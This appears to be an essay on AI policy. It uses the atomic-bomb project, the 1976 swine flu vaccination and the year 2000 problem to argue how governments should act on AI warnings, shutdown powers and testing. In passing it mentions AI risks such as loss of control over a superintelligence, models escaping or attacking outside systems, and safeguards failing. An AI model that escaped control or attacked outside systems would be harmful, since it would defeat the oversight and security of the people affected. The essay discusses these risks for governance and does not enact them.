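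Frisch and Peierls's estimate that a bomb would need about a pound of uranium-235 was far too low. In 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD, set up to check the idea, estimated ten kilograms, about 20 times as much. But Frisch and Peierls had said that number was the uncertain one, and their conclusion still held. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun with more scepticism than belief. It now expected that a bomb existing aircraft could carry would be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the committee's influence in Washington to its specific plans for producing a bomb and the high standing of its scientists.

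Even this report nearly went unread, because Lyman Briggs, who ran the committee that Roosevelt had set up after Einstein's letter, put the British papers in his safe and didn't show them to his members. Mark Oliphant, the physicist who had passed on the memorandum, discovered this when he flew to the United States in August 1941. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* recounts how he told the committee to work only on the bomb, which he said would cost $25 million, and then toured the country lobbying leading scientists. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, briefed Roosevelt on 9 October and stressed how uncertain the project was. The president allowed research but not production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, and approved Bush's plans the following January.

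The memorandum moved officials further than the letter because they could act on it. Einstein had told Roosevelt that a bomb was conceivable, which left the president little to do except appoint a committee. Bush could give him an amount of uranium, a method, a cost and a date, all checked by scientists he trusted. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was already at war when Frisch and Peierls wrote, and Roosevelt gave his approval six weeks after Pearl Harbor. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History still considers the letter vital, and without it there might have been no committee for Oliphant to lobby.

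People who want to warn officials about AI could copy Frisch and Peierls. Famous signatures can start a conversation, as ControlAI found with British lawmakers. But a memorandum can give an official something to order the next morning if it names the model, describes the dangerous ability and proposes a three-week experiment to settle the main doubt. It should also name a remedy. Frisch and Peierls thought no shelter would work against the bomb, so they recommended a "counter-threat with a similar bomb", and governments followed their advice.

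### When a convinced government races

In response to the British plans, James Conant, who worked with Bush, said in September 1941, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2014). The museum's *The Race for the Bomb* notes that before 1943 the Germans had concluded that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. The Americans didn't know this, so General Leslie Groves, who ran their project, sent a mission into Europe with the advancing troops to find out how far the German programme had got. The mission's scientific leader concluded in November 1944 that the Germans had made almost no progress.

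The American project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because the reason for the work no longer existed, but almost nobody followed him. Szilard, who had urged the United States to act because he feared a German bomb, was by 1945 afraid of what the United States would do with its own, and he drafted a petition for the project's scientists to sign.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence before anyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a race would defeat itself, and found that the idea had not yet much influenced American policy. A president who came to believe that superintelligence was two years away could easily take up the idea.

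Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States might lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it built. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could each expect to win. A government might also strike early if it feared that a rival's AI could soon find its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could keep submarines hidden even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

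They also think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, lists four assumptions behind the case for racing, including that a rival is racing or soon will be. That assumption proved wrong about Germany. But Germany never had a serious bomb project, whereas Chinese companies' models are only months behind American ones. An American government that relaxed because of the German example could therefore be making a mistake.

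The Manhattan Project's defenders have a good reply to critics who judge it in hindsight. German scientists had discovered fission, and a large part of a Berlin institute had been working on uranium since 1940. Nobody in London or Washington could be sure that the Germans would give up, and underestimating them might have lost the war. A president who knew as little about Beijing's plans for AI could make the same argument.

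The reply is weaker for AI if the main danger is loss of control. A country could build an atomic bomb to deter another country that had one, but a second superintelligence would not help people regain control of the first, and they might lose control of both.

A government that starts a national project anyway should write down at the start what evidence about its rival would lead it to end the project. People outside the project should then check for that evidence on fixed dates. In the Second World War, the investigators looking into Germany's atomic bomb program reported to General Leslie Groves. He was in charge of building the American bomb, so he had little reason to recommend stopping when they found so little.

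### Taking over the companies

A government might also respond to a warning by taking over the AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless or insecure project could do more damage to national security than leaving the work with the companies. There are also serious arguments for a takeover. The paper cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect a model's weights from a determined state without government help. A single project might also use so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would in effect ban private training.

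*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls an American national project very dangerous and expects it to alarm other countries. It also says the project's leaders might decide that their strategy is too risky and start designing the technology to enforce a halt instead. The Manhattan Project gives little reason to expect this, because its leaders kept building the bomb after its original purpose had disappeared.

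Washington discussed milder measures in June 2026. Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, and Bernie Sanders wanted the companies to hand over shares as a tax. David Sacks opposed the Sanders plan and warned against nationalisation, Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, told other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", according to Fortune (2026). *What AI nationalization could really look like* describes a complete takeover as highly unlikely outside an extraordinary crisis, and control through government contracts and reviews before release as easier to imagine. A government that believed the warnings about AI would expect such a crisis, so the exception could apply.

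Even a minority stake in an AI company would give the government a reason to dislike a halt, since its shares would lose value. Any shutdown law should cover models that the government owns or runs, and independent evaluators should have the same access to them as to private ones. Otherwise officials could remove the most dangerous model from outside inspection by nationalising it, and they might not give it back for years. Congress made nuclear technology a federal monopoly in 1946 and did not let private companies own reactors until 1954.

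### The pandemic that never came

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had caused the worst influenza pandemic on record. One soldier died, and blood tests showed that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits. On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers concluded that a pandemic was possible. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population. President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month, and Congress gave it $135 million.

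The 1976 swine flu vaccination program was hurried because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, as they did at the end of every season. Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that production could not have resumed for several months after the slaughter.

Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Doctors had found more cases than expected among vaccinated people of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and death. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a figure of about ten excess cases per million vaccinations in 1976, or roughly 400 in all. About one vaccinated person in two million died of the syndrome, or some 20 people. Swine flu did not spread beyond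 Fort Dix, so the vaccine probably killed more people than the virus.

The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to study what had happened. Their 1978 book, *The Swine Flu Affair*, blamed overconfident specialists who reasoned from very little evidence and pressed their superiors to decide more than they had to. Manufacturers needed a supply of fertilized eggs, so the government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, but it could have decided later whether to use it. One adviser had wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait. In the last chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have tied mass vaccination to a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

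Sencer and his superior refused on principle to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. Ford heard in March that there was a strong possibility of one and in July that one was still possible, but without a number he couldn't tell whether the risk had fallen. Neustadt and Fineberg advise officials whose experts won't give probabilities to ask them what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead.

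Sencer and Donald Millar, who helped run the programme, still defended it 30 years later. They argue that if the virus had spread, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed its small risk, and that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating because of Fort Dix alone deserves serious debate. Their argument is sound for making the vaccine but weaker for giving it to people. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months if the virus had come back.

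For AI, preparing for a halt is like making the vaccine, and ordering a halt is like injecting it. The comparison fails on timing, because two months might have been soon enough for influenza, but a government that waits two months after a developer publishes a dangerous model can no longer recall it. AI experts also have less evidence than the influenza specialists, who went wrong even though they could study the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. AI experts therefore have even more reason to state their uncertainty openly.

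One major strength of the 1976 programme was the system CDC had set up to look for side effects, which gave officials the evidence they needed to stop. A government that orders an AI shutdown should look for side effects too. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 in June 2026, organisations that defend computer networks lost a tool they had been using for three days. An evaluator could track what such users fail to do without it, so that officials see the side effects of their order while it is still in force.

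### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would not be able to tell 2000 from 1900. Peter de Jager noticed this in 1977, on his first day as a computer operator at IBM, but his managers told him to relax because the problem was 23 years away. He published a warning called "Doomsday 2000" in 1993 and testified to the US Congress in 1996.

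By common estimates, governments and companies then spent more than $300 billion worldwide on repairs. Canada put more than 10,000 troops on duty in case essential services failed. American and Russian officers sat together at a base in Colorado for just over two weeks so that neither country would mistake a computer error for a missile launch by the other.

Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. Sceptics concluded that the alarm had been false, and pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less and fared about as well. Programmers answered that they had found and repaired many real faults, and that countries which started late depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had already made for everyone. Both sides are probably partly right. Banks could hardly have left their systems alone, but some of the money must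 have gone on equipment that would have worked anyway. The argument continues because nobody can find out what would have happened without the repairs.

Successful action against an AI catastrophe would lead to the same argument over whether the danger had been real, and opponents would soon call for the measures to be repealed. Good records of tests would help answer them. In the 1990s an engineer could set a computer's clock forward to see whether it would fail. AI can't be tested that way, but a developer that repairs a model can keep the old version in isolation and let an evaluator run the same tests on both. OpenAI's comparison of its agents with and without their usual safeguards is an example. If the old version keeps attacking outside systems and the repaired one doesn't, the results will give critics evidence beyond the company's word that the repair mattered.

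The year 2000 problem was much easier to deal with than AI in most other ways. Everyone knew the date, engineers understood the fault, and companies benefited from fixing their own computers. An AI company that stops training may lose customers to a rival, so its managers have less reason to cooperate.

### When a predicted date passes

Geoffrey Hinton's one-year deadline was a deadline for safeguards, not a predicted date for a catastrophe. But if nothing terrible has happened by the autumn of 2027, opponents will probably use it to discredit later warnings.

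The mistake damaged CDC's reputation. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion. The two men expected that for some years people would accuse it of crying wolf whenever it proposed something new in preventive medicine. The general public's opinion of CDC seemed to have changed very little. The damage was among doctors, journalists, members of Congress and officials, and people who warn about AI need to convince the same groups.

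How much a quiet year should damage a forecaster depends on what the forecaster predicted. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that an alarmed forecaster or a sceptic is right. The forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe within a year, and the sceptic gives 1 per cent. If the year passes quietly, the official's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.99)

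or about 41 per cent, which is a small loss. If the forecaster had said 95 per cent, it should fall to about 5 per cent.

The best argument against giving a probability is that nobody listens to one, and an unheard warning can't do any good. Hinton's one-year deadline made headlines, and a 30 per cent chance might not have. But campaigners can be definite about when officials must decide and still give a probability for the disaster. They can also publish predictions about smaller events that could be checked within months, such as whether a model will break into a defended network in a government test. A forecaster who gets most of those right will still have some credibility when a larger prediction looks wrong.

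Government testers have more to lose from a false alarm than campaigners do. Neustadt and Fineberg fault Sencer for acting as a salesman instead of giving his superiors the data and letting them judge. Staff at CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute who find a dangerous capability should report how likely they think harm is and what would change their minds. If they also campaign for a particular law, a false alarm will make officials doubt their next test result too.

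### Emergency powers after the emergency

A president with the power to stop a dangerous model can also use that power against a company he dislikes. In early 2026, during a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. That June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models out of use, and outsiders had no way to tell whether the reason was safety or a grudge against the company.

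Supporters of a shutdown law can reply that these events happened without one. Presidents already have vague powers, and a statute listing the grounds for an order would give judges a standard for reviewing it. The government also lifted the June controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had made its repairs.

Governments often keep emergency powers long after the crisis that prompted them. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and put expiry dates on 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The national emergency over Iran that President Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 is still in force, because every president since has renewed it.

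An expiry date is a weak safeguard if the official who holds the power can also renew it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a Secretary of Commerce could keep renewing a 90-day order by making new findings. Congress could allow one renewal and require a court to approve any more. Emergency powers are harder to limit in time for AI than for most emergencies, because the danger from a model may last as long as copies of it exist. A judge could extend an order for that reason, but the government would have to prove each time that the danger remained.

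The law could protect disfavoured companies by requiring the Secretary to explain why equally capable models from other companies may stay in use. Some of the explanation might have to remain secret, but an independent reviewer with a security clearance could read it and publish a yes or no on whether the evidence supports the order. Written conditions for lifting the order would also help, because a company that met them could ask a court to enforce them.

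### Laws written in a panic

The swine flu programme also led Congress to pass a law for the wrong reason. In January 1976, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed compensating people harmed by recommended vaccines. A member of the Surgeon General's staff sent the proposal back with a note reading "This is not a problem." That summer the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits, and the bill to do so made little progress.

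On 2 August officials learned that several men had died of what looked like influenza after an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Laboratory tests had ruled out influenza by 4 August, and the illness later became known as Legionnaires' disease. Congress passed the liability bill within a week anyway. Neustadt and Fineberg think that without those deaths, the bill might still have been waiting two years later.

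Congress could pass an AI law in response to an incident that AI did not cause, such as an ordinary network outage. It could also write a law that fits the last incident too closely. If it considered only Hugging Face, it could pass strict rules for isolating test machines, even though the next emergency might be a stolen model or a biological weapon.

Panic can help to pass a necessary law, though. The vaccine programme could not go ahead without the liability law, and calm argument had failed to get one passed. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is close may reasonably prefer a flawed law this month to a good one in two years. But the liability law dealt with a simple obstacle that everyone involved understood. Haste is more likely to produce serious mistakes in a shutdown law, which has to work on systems that even their developers understand poorly.

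Congress can also act quickly without a panic if a bill is narrow enough. In 1998, more than a year before the deadline, it took less than three months to pass a law encouraging companies to share information about year 2000 computer faults and repairs. A similar law could protect AI companies that tell one another about escapes and failed safeguards. Broader emergency laws should require Congress to vote on them again with better information by a set date, perhaps a year after they pass.

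A senior health official told Neustadt and Fineberg that the 1976 programme had needed "a day around the table brainstorming Murphy's Law", the rule that anything that can go wrong will. They recommended inviting people who run health programmes in states and cities, because those people would have to carry out the plan. Before voting on a power to shut down AI models, a congressional committee could spend a day with data-centre managers and hospital administrators. One of them would probably ask what happens to patients if the government switches off a model that a hospital's scheduling system depends on.
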